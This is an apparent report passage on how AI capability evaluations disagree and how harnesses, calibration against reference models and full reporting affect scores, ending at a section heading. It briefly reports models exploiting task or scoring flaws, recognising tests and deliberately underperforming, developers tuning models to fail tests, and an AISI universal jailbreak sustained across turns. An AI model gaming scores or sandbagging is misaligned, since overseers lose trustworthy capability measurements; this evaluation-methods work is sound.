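Matched pairs can expose a specific weakness in a grader. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for checking AI judgement in science teaching, pairs a verified case with a minimally altered copy containing an error that a competent evaluator should notice. For the petunia test, two plans that were identical except that one named a specific DNA vector and the other a generic one would have shown directly that the automatic grader was lenient.

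The labels need documentation too. ISO 33406 covers reference materials whose important property is a category instead of a quantity. As *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (2025) explains, a producer who assigns the category by comparison with reference data or another material has to name that reference. By analogy, a transcript labelled "success" should come with a record of the rubric or program used to assign the label. But even perfectly labelled transcripts can't be used to check earlier stages of the evaluation. If a harness stops a model just before it finds the flag, every grader will correctly mark the transcript as a failure.

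An evaluator can use these references together to look for the source of an error. Suppose a reference model with an assigned value of 50 scores 38 in the evaluator's own implementation. If the evaluator's grader labels the shared transcripts correctly, the grader is probably not at fault. If the model then scores 50 when the same evaluator runs it in the reference harness, the evaluator's computers and staff are probably not the cause either. The 12-point difference most likely comes from the tasks, prompts, tools or budget in the evaluator's own implementation.

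### A calibration round, step by step

The organiser first chooses several reference models, spread from weak to strong, and freezes them. A public name is not enough to identify a model. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that a hosted model's weights, safety filters and serving software can all change while its name stays the same. The organiser would therefore need a copy of the weights, a cryptographic hash that participants could use to verify their own copies, and a record of the settings and serving software. Open-weight models are the easiest to freeze this way.

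Each reference model then needs an assigned value, and how to assign one without ground truth is a separate problem. The participants should not simply vote on it. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2023), the final draft of the current standard for organisers of proficiency testing, distinguishes ordinary proficiency testing from comparisons that assign values to reference materials. Laboratories must establish their competence in advance for the latter. A comparison among evaluators who have not done so can show how much they disagree, but it is a poor basis for certifying a reference model.

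The organiser distributes the models without disclosing the assigned values and, if possible, without revealing which model is which. An evaluator who knows the expected score may stop adjusting the harness once it produces that number, or may take more care than usual. Complete blinding would be difficult, since a model may have a recognisable style or give its own name. Participants use the same implementation as in their real work, fix their tasks, prompts, budget and grader beforehand, and report each score with its standard error.

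In an invented example, the organiser compares one evaluator's readings with the assigned values:

| Reference model | Assigned value | Evaluator's reading | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20 | 14 | −6 |
| Middle | 50 | 38 | −12 |
| Strong | 80 | 62 | −18 |

The bias is range-dependent, so the organiser fits a line. Between the weak and the strong model, the assigned value rises by 60 points and the reading by 48. The slope is therefore 48/60, or 0.8, and the intercept is 14 − 0.8 × 20, or −2:

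reading = −2 + 0.8 × level

To correct the reading of a new model, the evaluator solves the equation for the level:

corrected level = (reading + 2) / 0.8

A new model that scores 54 has a corrected level of (54 + 2)/0.8, or 70, assuming it responds to the harness in the same way as the reference models did.

The correction also enlarges the random error. Adding 2 has no effect on the spread of repeated readings, but dividing by 0.8 multiplies it by 1.25. If the reading has a standard error of 4, the corrected value has a standard error of 5, and the 95% interval changes from about 46 to 62 to about 60 to 80. If a company requires safeguards at 65 or above, the raw interval lies wholly below the threshold, whereas the corrected value lies above it, though its interval still includes 65. Calibration cannot fix an evaluation that barely distinguishes weak models from strong ones, because a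 low slope greatly enlarges the error. With a slope of 0.2 instead of 0.8, the standard error would grow from 4 to 20.

The figure of 5 treats the fitted line as exact. If the readings of the three reference models also have standard errors of 4, the line is uncertain too, and the standard error of a corrected level x becomes approximately:

5 × √(1 + 1/3 + (x − 50)²/1800)

In this formula, 3 is the number of reference models, 50 is the mean of their assigned values, and 1800 is the sum of the squared distances from that mean. The result is about 6.2 at a level of 70. At 95, which is beyond the strongest reference, it is about 7.8, assuming the straight line continues that far. More runs of the reference models would reduce the part that comes from the line, but not errors in the assigned values. If all three values were 3 points too high, every corrected result would also be 3 points too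 high.

Real readings would not fall exactly on a line. If the middle model's reading had been 46, it would have been 8 points above the line between the other two. With standard errors of 4, chance could explain that gap, but so could a real bend in the evaluator's response. To tell these apart, an organiser needs more reference models or more runs of each. If the pattern is clear, it may be better for the evaluator to look for the cause than to apply a correction, as Beauchamp and colleagues recommend for physical measurements. For instance, a budget that stops strong models too early could produce a slope below 1, and the evaluator could fix this by raising the budget.

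The organiser also has to repeat the round on a schedule, partly because the best models keep improving. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests methods that predict a model's performance using a small set of reference models. For a method that compares models in pairs, removing the strongest references hurt the predictions substantially more than removing the weakest. Dangerous-capability evaluations matter most for new models that may be stronger than any existing reference, so the organiser would have to keep adding strong ones. Keeping some old references in each new round would link the scales, much as laboratories measure each new batch of a WHO standard against the previous one. An evaluator who changes a prompt, budget or grader between rounds would also need to rerun the references, because each correction applies to only one implementation.

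### What the Inspect Evals check covers

For capability tests, the closest routine practice is the check that contributors to the Inspect Evals repository make on new implementations. The UK AI Security Institute created the repository with two other organisations, and by mid-2025 it held more than 70 evaluations, including Cybench. Abbas and colleagues report that contributors run advanced models in the new implementation and check that the results are within 5% of the reference implementation's. If the difference is larger, they look for the reason. Such differences are fairly common, because the original researchers often do not publish details such as the sampling temperature or model version. The check already does part of what a calibration round would do, since contributors find discrepancies and look for their causes.

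Comparing a new implementation's score with the published score is a weak test when contributors can afford to run only part of an evaluation. They use the full dataset where feasible, but often they run a random subset limited to $100 or to 10–20% of the data. Suppose the published score on a test of 200 questions is 70%. A score on a fifth of those questions, or 40, has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. With a tolerance of 5 points, a perfect copy will often fail and a faulty copy will often pass. A fifth of Cybench's 40 tasks would be only eight, so each task would move the score by 12.5 points. Agents may fail every task in such a sample, in which case contributors read the logs to check that the failures do not come from an obvious fault they could fix.

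The comparison also depends on the published result, which nobody has certified as an assigned value. Abbas and colleagues report that some reference implementations contain bugs, and a faithful copy may reproduce them. Contributors use advanced models, so they may miss a discrepancy that affects only weaker ones. Their results also cannot show how the implementation will behave with models stronger than today's. For consistency, the maintainers test models without special elicitation, which they acknowledge may favour some models. A match under those conditions is little evidence of how the implementation performs when an evaluator tries to draw out a model's full ability.

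Contributors have to repeat the manual tests whenever an implementation changes. Abbas and colleagues hope to automate these tests, and they also propose a shared database of trusted evaluation logs so that organisations do not have to keep reproducing one another's results. The database could supply the fixed transcripts for comparing graders.

### Who could run the rounds, and what accreditation would add

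An organiser would need to be independent of the companies it tests for and able to handle dangerous material securely. CAISI is already the US government's main point of contact with industry for testing advanced models, and NIST runs a consortium with task groups on evaluation methods and draft testing standards. Metrology institutes such as the National Physical Laboratory have relevant experience with other kinds of measurement. The international network behind the NAAIMES guidance, whose members have already tested models jointly, could connect national rounds.

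Private evaluators would also have to take part. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a field with immature standards, in which evaluators usually work under individually negotiated, confidential contracts and depend on developers' goodwill for access. Evaluators could, however, run open-weight reference models without asking a developer. Automated tests of these models need not be expensive. Running three reference models three times on each of the 39 Cybench tasks would cost at most about $740 in usage, plus staff time, at the limit of $2.10 per run that Kassianik and colleagues used for most models. Trials with human participants would cost far more, and few evaluators could afford to repeat them for calibration alone.

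Accreditation lets an outside body confirm that an evaluator is competent. In other industries, laboratories demonstrate their competence by complying with ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing and calibration laboratories. Interference Technology's *ISO/IEC standard to keep laboratory testers on their toes* explains that laboratories gain more confidence in their results by joining comparisons whose organisers follow ISO/IEC 17043. *Proficiency testing*, from Italy's national accreditation body, Accredia, describes a system in which the organisers of such comparisons are themselves accredited. ISO/IEC defines "laboratories" to include any organisation that provides information from tests, so AI evaluators would fit the wording.

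Like traceability in medicine, accreditation does not by itself make results agree, since two competent evaluators can still have different biases. The audit scheme that *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes has a similar gap. It has four levels of assurance and calls for accredited evaluators from the second level up, at a cost of roughly $1 million or more per audit. At the second level, auditors might conclude, for example, that they have independently reproduced a company's capability evaluations. This could expose selective reporting, but if the auditors use the company's own harness, their results will share the harness's bias.

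Illinois will require independent audits without requiring accredited measurement. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Starting in 2028, they must hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's main safety requirements. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have "demonstrated competence", including experience with specialists in the safety of advanced models. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The audit provisions do not mention accreditation, ISO/IEC 17025 or proficiency testing. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the California and New York laws have no audit requirement.

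Each of these developers could still commit to shared references in the safety framework that the Illinois law requires it to publish and follow. The framework must describe how the company incorporates national and international standards, how it assesses whether a model has reached a dangerous threshold, and how it uses outside evaluators. If a company promised in its framework to use only accredited evaluators, or only readings calibrated against reference models, the auditor would have to check that it had done so. Without such a promise, a company could pass its audit even if the readings it compared with its thresholds were biased.

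## The case for fitting the harness to the claim and reporting it in full

Someone who misuses an AI model can choose any harness. A group attacking a company's network would give the model good tools, pay for long runs and rewrite the harness whenever it limited the model. A shared harness with a smaller budget or worse memory could miss a capability that the attackers would find. On the second view, an evaluator should therefore start with the claim the result has to support, choose a harness suited to that claim, and publish enough detail for others to judge the choice.

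METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do autonomously, made this case in guidelines from 2024. Someone may steal a model and train it further, and nobody can predict what people will achieve with a widely available model through clever prompting and tools. A developer might also have adjusted a model to fail the test tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability, which is harder to hide from an evaluator who works to draw that ability out.

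METR also advises evaluators to ask why a model failed. Some failures are spurious, for instance when a bug cuts off the instructions or when the model refuses a request that a little extra training would make it accept. Evaluators should fix these, or even count the run as a success. Other failures are real, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept. Evaluators should try to overcome these on practice tasks, but count them as failures in the final test. Some failures fall in between because fixing them involves a trade-off. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but making it less careful could hurt it on other tasks. METR called these recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet run a full evaluation using them. But if the distinction is roughly right, a low score from a fixed harness is hard to interpret, because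 it may mix failures that an attacker could easily fix with failures that reflect the model's limits.

### Three kinds of claim

OpenAI's playbook of May 2026 applies similar reasoning to AI agents that work through many steps with tools. It distinguishes three kinds of claim and recommends a harness for each:

| Claim | Harness | Evidence to report |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do a certain kind of task when someone tries hard to make it | The strongest credible set-up, with tools and a budget that a capable user would have | Harness, tools, budget, cost, and why the set-up is a fair stand-in for the claimed capability |
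| Model A outperforms model B | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with one shared harness or a fixed set chosen in advance | The shared set-up, token use, cost and known limitations |
| The safeguards withstand a given kind of attacker | The strongest credible attack available to that attacker | The safeguards tested, the method of attack, the harness and the effort allowed |

A harness that suits the second claim may be wrong for the first. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many steps. The model did better when the harness used compaction, which condenses the earlier part of a long run while keeping the information the model needs. A shared harness without compaction would have been equally simple for every model, but it would have made GPT-5.5 look weaker than it is. This result comes from a developer testing its own model on its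 own ranges.

As its other example, OpenAI's playbook reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) raised the budget on a cyber range from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and performance improved by up to 59%. If this is a relative gain, it would lift a score of 40 to nearly 64. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so even the higher score is a lower bound. In such cases, OpenAI wants evaluators to report the score as a lower bound and describe it as performance under that harness and budget.

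It also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success. Suppose an attempt costs $50 and succeeds 2% of the time. An attacker who can afford to keep trying needs 50 attempts on average, which cost $2,500, so the low success rate looks more reassuring than it should. This matters most in fields such as hacking, where an attacker can easily tell whether an attempt has worked.

OpenAI cites AISI's work on GPT-5.5 for claims about safeguards. AISI's specialists found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that made the model produce prohibited material across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that maintained the pattern across turns. A test with ordinary prompts could have supported only a claim about resistance to simpler attacks. OpenAI warns that too large a budget can exaggerate the danger, so the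 evaluator has to decide which attacker the test represents.

A strong harness can still produce an invalid score. Models sometimes get credit by exploiting a flaw in the task or the scoring program. METR's estimate of how long a task GPT-5.4 could complete fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after reviewers discounted such successes. Scores are also too high if the model has seen the answers before, and too low if it refuses, if the task is impossible, or if the model recognises the test and deliberately does badly. OpenAI asks evaluators to check for these problems and to state how confirmed cases affected the score.

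### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, is an unusually clear illustration. It puts a model into unfamiliar games without instructions and compares how many actions the model needs with how many human players needed. The games require a model to learn and plan over many steps, though they do not test a dangerous capability.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the benchmark's own harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the difficulty to two features of that harness. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction.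 On the benchmark's public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. These figures don't separate the effects of the two changes.

In September 2026, the benchmark's owner ran a similar comparison itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from two harnesses. The Standard harness has the same minimal interface for every model and lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses context-management features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, these preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compact long conversations. The best scores were 62.7% and 99.9%, but they came from different settings for how much the model reasons. The full results allow a comparison at each setting:

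| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The Provider Adapter runs were also cheaper at every setting. At maximum effort they cost about $17,000, compared with $26,000 in the Standard harness.

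Astra's 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% both came from the Standard harness, so comparing them shows how much better Astra did under the same conditions. The 99.9% supports a claim about what Astra can do with the context management that OpenAI provides. Comparing it with Sol's 7.8% exaggerates the progress between the models, because the harness changed as well. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the technology news site, like others, had made this comparison in its coverage.

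Even the controlled comparison supports only a limited claim. Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 by 62.7% to 30.2% in the Standard harness, but TNW reports that Opus 5 cleared every level in a harness built by Nvidia. Astra's lead is therefore evidence about how the models perform with minimal support, and it doesn't show that Astra can reach a level of play that Opus 5 cannot.

If ARC-AGI-3 measured a dangerous capability, a company deciding on safeguards would need the higher figure. The Provider Adapter relies on documented features that any developer can use, as TNW points out, so an attacker with ordinary access could use them too. An evaluator with only the Standard result would underestimate Astra's score in such an attacker's hands by more than 35 points.

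ARC Prize has a good reason for keeping the Standard harness. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the benchmark is supposed to measure the model's general intelligence, not people's ingenuity in building a system for one task. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a handmade harness scored 97.1% on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Compaction is a general feature users can switch on for any long task, whereas a handmade harness may contain its designers' knowledge of a particular game. Both can be realistic in a safety test, since an attacker might build software for a single target. But success with such software is evidence about that kind of target and may not carry over to others.

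### What a full report contains

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer should disclose about benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Its 28 criteria cover the threat a test addresses, the test's construction and grading, elicitation, the results, a human or other baseline, and the interpretation. The developer's report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion, and only information in that report counts.

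For full credit on elicitation, the developer has to state which version of the model it tested, which safeguards were active and how hard the testers tried to get around them. It also has to describe the prompts, tools and sampling settings, and give the limits on time or tokens. A developer may withhold from the public the details that could help an attacker if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government institute, which then confirms them in the report. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a piece in which the Canadian institute takes a similar position. The institute argues for as much transparency as possible about aims and methods, but for withholding sensitive data and details of successful attacks on safeguards.

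McCaslin and colleagues also want developers to report whether they ran the test under alternative conditions and what the results were. In their invented example, a model scores 47.3% in the standard set-up and 52.6% with additional scaffolding (a more elaborate harness). It scores 63.7% when it also has more resources and the evaluator counts the best of five runs. In another of their examples, a score below 60% is strong evidence that a model lacks the capability of concern. If that rule applied here, only the first two results would count as such evidence. The third set-up changes both the resources and the way of counting, so even in this example of good reporting, readers can't tell which change raised the score.

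Government guidance also lets the harness vary with the goal, but is stricter about scoring. *Best Practice*, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) finished in July 2026, says that evaluators should always use the same criteria, rubrics and graders for results they want to compare, because otherwise a difference may come from the judging. How far they should standardise prompts and settings depends on what they want to learn. A prompt that works badly with a model reveals little about how well that model would perform with a better one.

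Evaluators who adjust a harness to a model by trying many prompts and keeping the best one may end up with a prompt that happens to suit the test items. NAAIMES therefore recommends adjusting the prompts and settings on one part of the data and reporting results only from another part, typically 20–30% of the items. For Cybench's 40 tasks, that leaves 8 to 12 for the final score. With 10 tasks and a success rate of about 50%, the standard error is roughly 16 percentage points. Unless more tasks are available, improving the elicitation this way can remove a bias but make the result less precise.

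NAAIMES excludes agent evaluations from the document's scope, although many of the document's practices apply to them. Agent evaluations are the tests that rely most heavily on the harness. According to AISI, the network plans to give agents particular attention in its next guidance.

The July NAAIMES document builds on NIST AI 800-2, in which CAISI recommends voluntary practices for automated benchmark evaluations of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* set a deadline of 31 March 2026 for comments on the initial public draft, and the NAAIMES document still links to that draft. NIST has since proposed a framework for organisations to design their own tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the draft framework as a four-stage alternative to one-size-fits-all evaluations.

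Current reporting is far from complete. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models into one database. In that database, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one item of the minimum information needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum output length or the temperature, which controls how random the output is. For tests of agents, the minimum also included a description of the evaluation plan and its limits, and both were always missing.

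For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers' records contained none of the basic information, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% of it on average. The database consists mostly of general benchmarks. It may also overstate the problem, because the researchers counted information as missing if it wasn't in the records they had collected. But record-keeping alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

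### What disclosure leaves unknown

More complete reports would help readers see why two scores might differ. Reuel and colleagues could compare 181 groups of results across organisations, and in 94 of them the scores diverged by more than 5%. That threshold doesn't account for random variation, so some of the differences may be due to chance. For the rest, a reader with complete reports could check whether the prompts, tools or budgets differed.

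The reader would still not know how much each difference matters. Suppose one evaluator tests a model with 10 million tokens and no compaction and reports 40%, while another tests a different model with 100 million tokens and compaction and reports 60%. Even if both describe their set-ups perfectly, nobody can work out what the first model would have scored in the second harness. AISI's gain of up to 59% does not answer this either, because it comes from particular models on a particular range.

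Testing alternative conditions gives some of the missing numbers, but the effect of one setting can depend on another. Raising Astra's reasoning effort from low to maximum added 45.2 points in the Standard harness but only 0.6 in the Provider Adapter harness, where its scores were already near the top of the scale. Testing every combination of settings would show these interactions, but six settings with two options each already make 64 set-ups, and few evaluators would have the resources to run them all. Under McCaslin and colleagues' criteria, a developer that tested no alternatives can still earn full credit by explaining why.

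The view also gives developers considerable influence over the measurement. OpenAI gives evaluators guidance on getting the most from its models, and a developer usually knows best how it trained a model and which settings suit it. But the developer also has an interest in the score. On an ordinary benchmark, a high score helps to sell the model, and OpenAI's article on the two settings ends by recommending that people compare models using the settings of OpenAI's own products. On a dangerous-capability test, a high score may require expensive safeguards or delay a release, so a developer could gain by leaving something useful out of its guidance. OpenAI's playbook discourages this by calling avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure", but an evaluator who relied on the guidance alone could not notice an omission. METR's guidelines contain a partial remedy, which is to have a second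 team try to improve substantially on the first team's result.

Developers can also choose among several valid results. TNW reports that a draft of OpenAI's announcement gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6% and that the published version gave a higher one. ARC Prize's results include scores of 98.6% and 99.9% at different levels of reasoning effort. After the launch, OpenAI also changed GPT-5.6 Sol's ExploitBench score from 5.5% to 11.5%, a result obtained with a level of reasoning that it does not offer commercially. OpenAI told Fortune, which had found the changes, that it was considering reversing the one to ExploitBench. The higher score might be relevant to what someone who stole the model could do, while the lower one is closer to what a customer can do. Full reporting would show readers which of these the developer had measured.

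When an independent organisation runs both set-ups, as ARC Prize did, the developer has less control over what gets published. Conflicts of interest are still possible. ARC Prize, for example, accepts donations from AI companies, although it says the money doesn't influence its testing.

### A reference harness as a minimum

Evaluators can keep a common harness without treating its score as the most a model can do. OpenAI asks people who test its models' capabilities to use Codex as a common minimum. They should at least run the model through the agent its users are likely to rely on, and they can add a stronger harness where the claim requires one. ARC Prize will likewise publish clearly labeled scores from both of its harnesses.

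The two scores can lead to different decisions. Suppose a company must add safeguards to any model that scores 80 or more:

| Invented model | Reference harness | Stronger harness | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 84 | Not needed | Add safeguards |
| Second | 60 | 83 | Add safeguards |
| Third | 60 | 65 | Below the threshold so far |

The first model crossed the threshold in the reference harness, so if that score is valid, further elicitation cannot change the decision. The second and third models have the same score in the reference harness and differ only in the stronger one. The extra elicitation added 23 points to the second model's score and 5 to the third's, which a written description of the harnesses could not have shown. The third model's result is still a lower bound, because a better harness might still raise it above 80.

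Codex is a more natural minimum for OpenAI's models than for its competitors' models. OpenAI also suggests the open-source version, Codex CLI, as a shared harness for comparing coding agents. Other companies train their models to work with different tools, so these models might do worse in Codex for reasons that have little to do with their ability. A shared reference harness would have to avoid favouring any developer, and evaluators would need to keep its version fixed, since a software update could change the scores.

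METR's guidelines recommend that, before relying on a result, evaluators apply their whole method to a reference model whose abilities they already know, such as GPT-4 at the time, and check that the score is in line with reasonable expectations. A surprisingly low score would suggest poor elicitation, which the evaluators could fix before testing the new model.

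## How far implementations disagree about the same model

Shared references are worth the effort only if evaluators' results differ by enough to change decisions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, but ARC Prize produced both scores and said which harness each came from. Readers are more likely to be misled when two evaluators report different results under the same test name.

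### Joint tests by government institutes

In October and November 2024, government institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested the same open model, Llama-3.1 405B, in a pilot for international testing. The network behind the NAAIMES guidance published the results under its earlier name, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). All three institutes ran GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with eight worked examples in the prompt and step-by-step reasoning. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, but the American result was 96.4% and Singapore's was 89.9%.

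The institutes exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the differences to token limits and to how their code parsed the model's answers. After the correction, Singapore's score was 96.2% and the share of answers marked wrong had fallen from 10.1% to 3.8%, so most of the apparent mistakes came from the implementation. The British result was 94.8%, still 1.6 points below the American one. If the published margins of 0.6 and 0.5 points are standard errors, that gap is about two standard errors, and chance might explain it.

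The institutes deliberately wrote different prompts for SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. The test's score, F1, gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the reference answer.

| Institute | Worked examples | Prompt | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 4 | Basic instructions | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | Basic instructions | 73.3 |
| United States | 0 | Detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |

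Debugging could not remove this 9.4-point spread, because all three prompts worked as intended. The American team had spent extra time improving its prompt. If the evaluation is meant to measure what the model can do when someone tries hard, the other two results are at least 5.2 and 9.4 points too low. If it is meant to measure what the model does with a plain request, the American result may be too high. The institutes suggested reporting how scores vary across several prompting strategies, which would describe the disagreement but not settle which score to use.

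The network's third exercise tested agents. In its cyber strand, the UK institute, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two openly released models, labelled E and F, on Cybench and the 79 tasks of InterCode CTF (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). The three began with a common set-up, including ten runs per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and then each varied different settings. The exercise therefore shows how sensitive the scores were to particular settings, but not how far apart three independently built implementations would have been.

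Most settings had little effect. In a statistical model of all the runs, neither changing the prompt nor removing one tool had a significant effect. When the evaluators removed the Python tool, for example, the models ran Python from the command line. Doubling the token budget to 5 million added almost no successes. The models were weak by Cybench's standards, solving only about one task in ten, and AISI's large gains from a bigger budget came from other models on another test. Model E had a higher average than Model F under every prompt Seah and colleagues tried.

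Temperature was the exception. Model E's average score on InterCode fell by about 39% when the evaluators raised the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15, while Model F's hardly changed. Seah and colleagues think Model F's score held steady because two other sampling settings restricted it to the more likely words. Two evaluators who both report a temperature of 1.0 may therefore have sampled with very different amounts of randomness.

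The InterCode tests also had faults. A keyword search found signs of problems with the test environment, such as a missing file or a timeout, in 13% of Model E's failed runs and 40% of Model F's. In one task, neither model could download a file that opens normally in a web browser, and both failed all ten runs. In another, the prompt misnamed a file, which caused four of ten runs to fail.

Seah and colleagues note that a more capable model could probably have found ways around these problems. But if every flagged run would otherwise have succeeded, which is unlikely, Model F would be slightly ahead of Model E. Using the success rates from the prompt comparison, E would gain about 4 points on its 67.5% and F about 17 points on its 56.5%.

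### Rankings and pass marks under different settings

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) asked in *SafetyRepro* how much a single evaluator could change a result by choosing among ordinary settings. They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen-2.5, Mistral and Yi-1.5) on five benchmarks. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs measure social bias, ToxiGen tests whether a model recognizes implied hate speech, and XSTest tests whether it refuses harmless requests. They used the same questions throughout, about 295 per benchmark.

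The settings were four prompt templates, three levels of randomness, three numbers of worked examples (zero, three or five), and two scoring methods. In free-form scoring, the model writes an answer and a program extracts it. In probability scoring, the program calculates how likely the model is to produce each candidate answer and picks the most likely one. Free-form scoring has 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 configurations. Probability scoring involves no randomness, so it has 4 × 3 = 12. Four benchmarks allow both methods and have 48 configurations each, while CrowS-Pairs allows only probability scoring and has 12. Three models therefore give 3 × (4 × 48 + 12) = 612 results, which Li and colleagues call cells.

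Their rank-flip rate measures how often the settings reverse a comparison between two models, A and B:

rank-flip rate = min(N₊, N₋) / N

Here N₊ is the number of configurations in which A scores higher, N₋ is the number in which B does, and N is the total, including ties. A rate of 0 means no configuration reverses the order. The maximum is 0.5, when each model scores higher in half of the configurations. The table gives the highest rate for any pair of models and how many of the six possible orderings of all three occurred.

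| Benchmark | Highest rank-flip rate | Orderings that occurred |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 23 of 48 (47.9%) | 5 |
| BBQ | 21 of 48 (43.8%) | 4 |
| ToxiGen | 17 of 48 (35.4%) | 5 |
| XSTest | 14 of 48 (29.2%) | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3 of 12 (25.0%) | 3 |

On XSTest, an evaluator could therefore have put the three models in any order using only settings that look ordinary. Part of the instability comes from mixing the two scoring methods, which do not measure quite the same thing. The highest rate on TruthfulQA is 47.9% with all settings included, but it falls to 36.1% with free-form scoring alone and to zero with probability scoring alone. Removing the less common settings (the step-by-step prompt and the highest level of randomness) lowers the 47.9% to 40.7%.

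A weakness of the rank-flip rate is that it counts a lead of one question as much as a lead of fifty. Three models of similar size are likely to have similar scores, so small changes can reverse their order and produce a high rate.

Li and colleagues also calculated a pass/fail flip rate for a single model, which is closer to the decisions in developers' safety frameworks. It is the probability that two configurations, picked at random, disagree about whether the model reaches a threshold. If a share p of n configurations gives a pass, there are np passes and n(1 − p) fails. They form np × n(1 − p) disagreeing pairs, out of n(n − 1)/2 pairs in all. Dividing the first number by the second gives:

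flip rate = 2n/(n − 1) × p(1 − p)

On TruthfulQA with a threshold of 50%, Mistral passed in half of its 48 configurations. The flip rate is the chance that two evaluators who pick different configurations at random reach opposite verdicts. Here it was 96/47 × 0.25, or 51.1%, the highest possible value for 48 configurations. On BBQ with a threshold of 70%, Qwen's flip rate was 49.6%. On XSTest and ToxiGen with a threshold of 50%, the rate was zero for all three models, because their scores varied by 35 to 43 points without crossing the threshold and every configuration gave a pass.

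Qwen's scores on TruthfulQA varied the most, from 14.0% to 69.3%. A setting that helped one model could hurt another. On the four benchmarks that allow free-form scoring, combinations of factors, such as a particular model with a particular prompt, accounted for 41% to 54% of the variation. The numerical precision of the weights also affected scores. Li and colleagues had compressed the models to fit on consumer graphics cards, and they compared these versions with less compressed ones in 54 matched tests. The median change was 1.7 points, but the largest was 20.7. Anyone who distributes a reference model would therefore have to fix its precision too.

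The researchers' own harness also had faults. An early version cut off the end of long prompts, which removed the question the model was supposed to answer. After the researchers fixed this and seven other problems, one score changed by about 51 percentage points, although the average changes were small. They found these problems by deliberately reviewing the code, which not every evaluator does.

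### One model in three common packages

Li and colleagues also ran Qwen through three widely used evaluation packages: EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness, Stanford's HELM, and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. They set each package to use 300 questions, no worked examples and no randomness.

| Package | TruthfulQA | BBQ |
|---|---|---|
| LM Evaluation Harness | 46.0% | Not included in the package |
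| HELM | 61.7% | 91.0% |
| Inspect | 67.7% | 68.3% |

The results span 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 points on BBQ. The packages may have drawn different questions, but this is unlikely to explain such large gaps. With two separate random samples of 300 questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 4 points on TruthfulQA and 3 on BBQ.

Li and colleagues warn that the packages measure different things. On TruthfulQA, LM Evaluation Harness compares the probabilities of complete answers. HELM also ranks candidate answers by probability but constructs them differently, and Inspect shows the model lettered options and compares the probabilities of the letters. A model may give a true answer the highest probability when it is written out in full, but not when it is represented by a letter. The 21.7-point gap is therefore not an estimate of any package's bias in measuring a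 single quantity. Li and colleagues also cannot determine how much of the gap comes from the prompt, the scoring or other causes without rewriting the tasks inside each package.

The caveat makes the gap harder to interpret, and it does not help a reader who sees only TruthfulQA scores of 46% and 68%. Both evaluators could truthfully report the same model, benchmark, number of examples and temperature. To understand the difference, the reader would also need to know how each package constructs and compares the candidate answers.

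### Re-running published results

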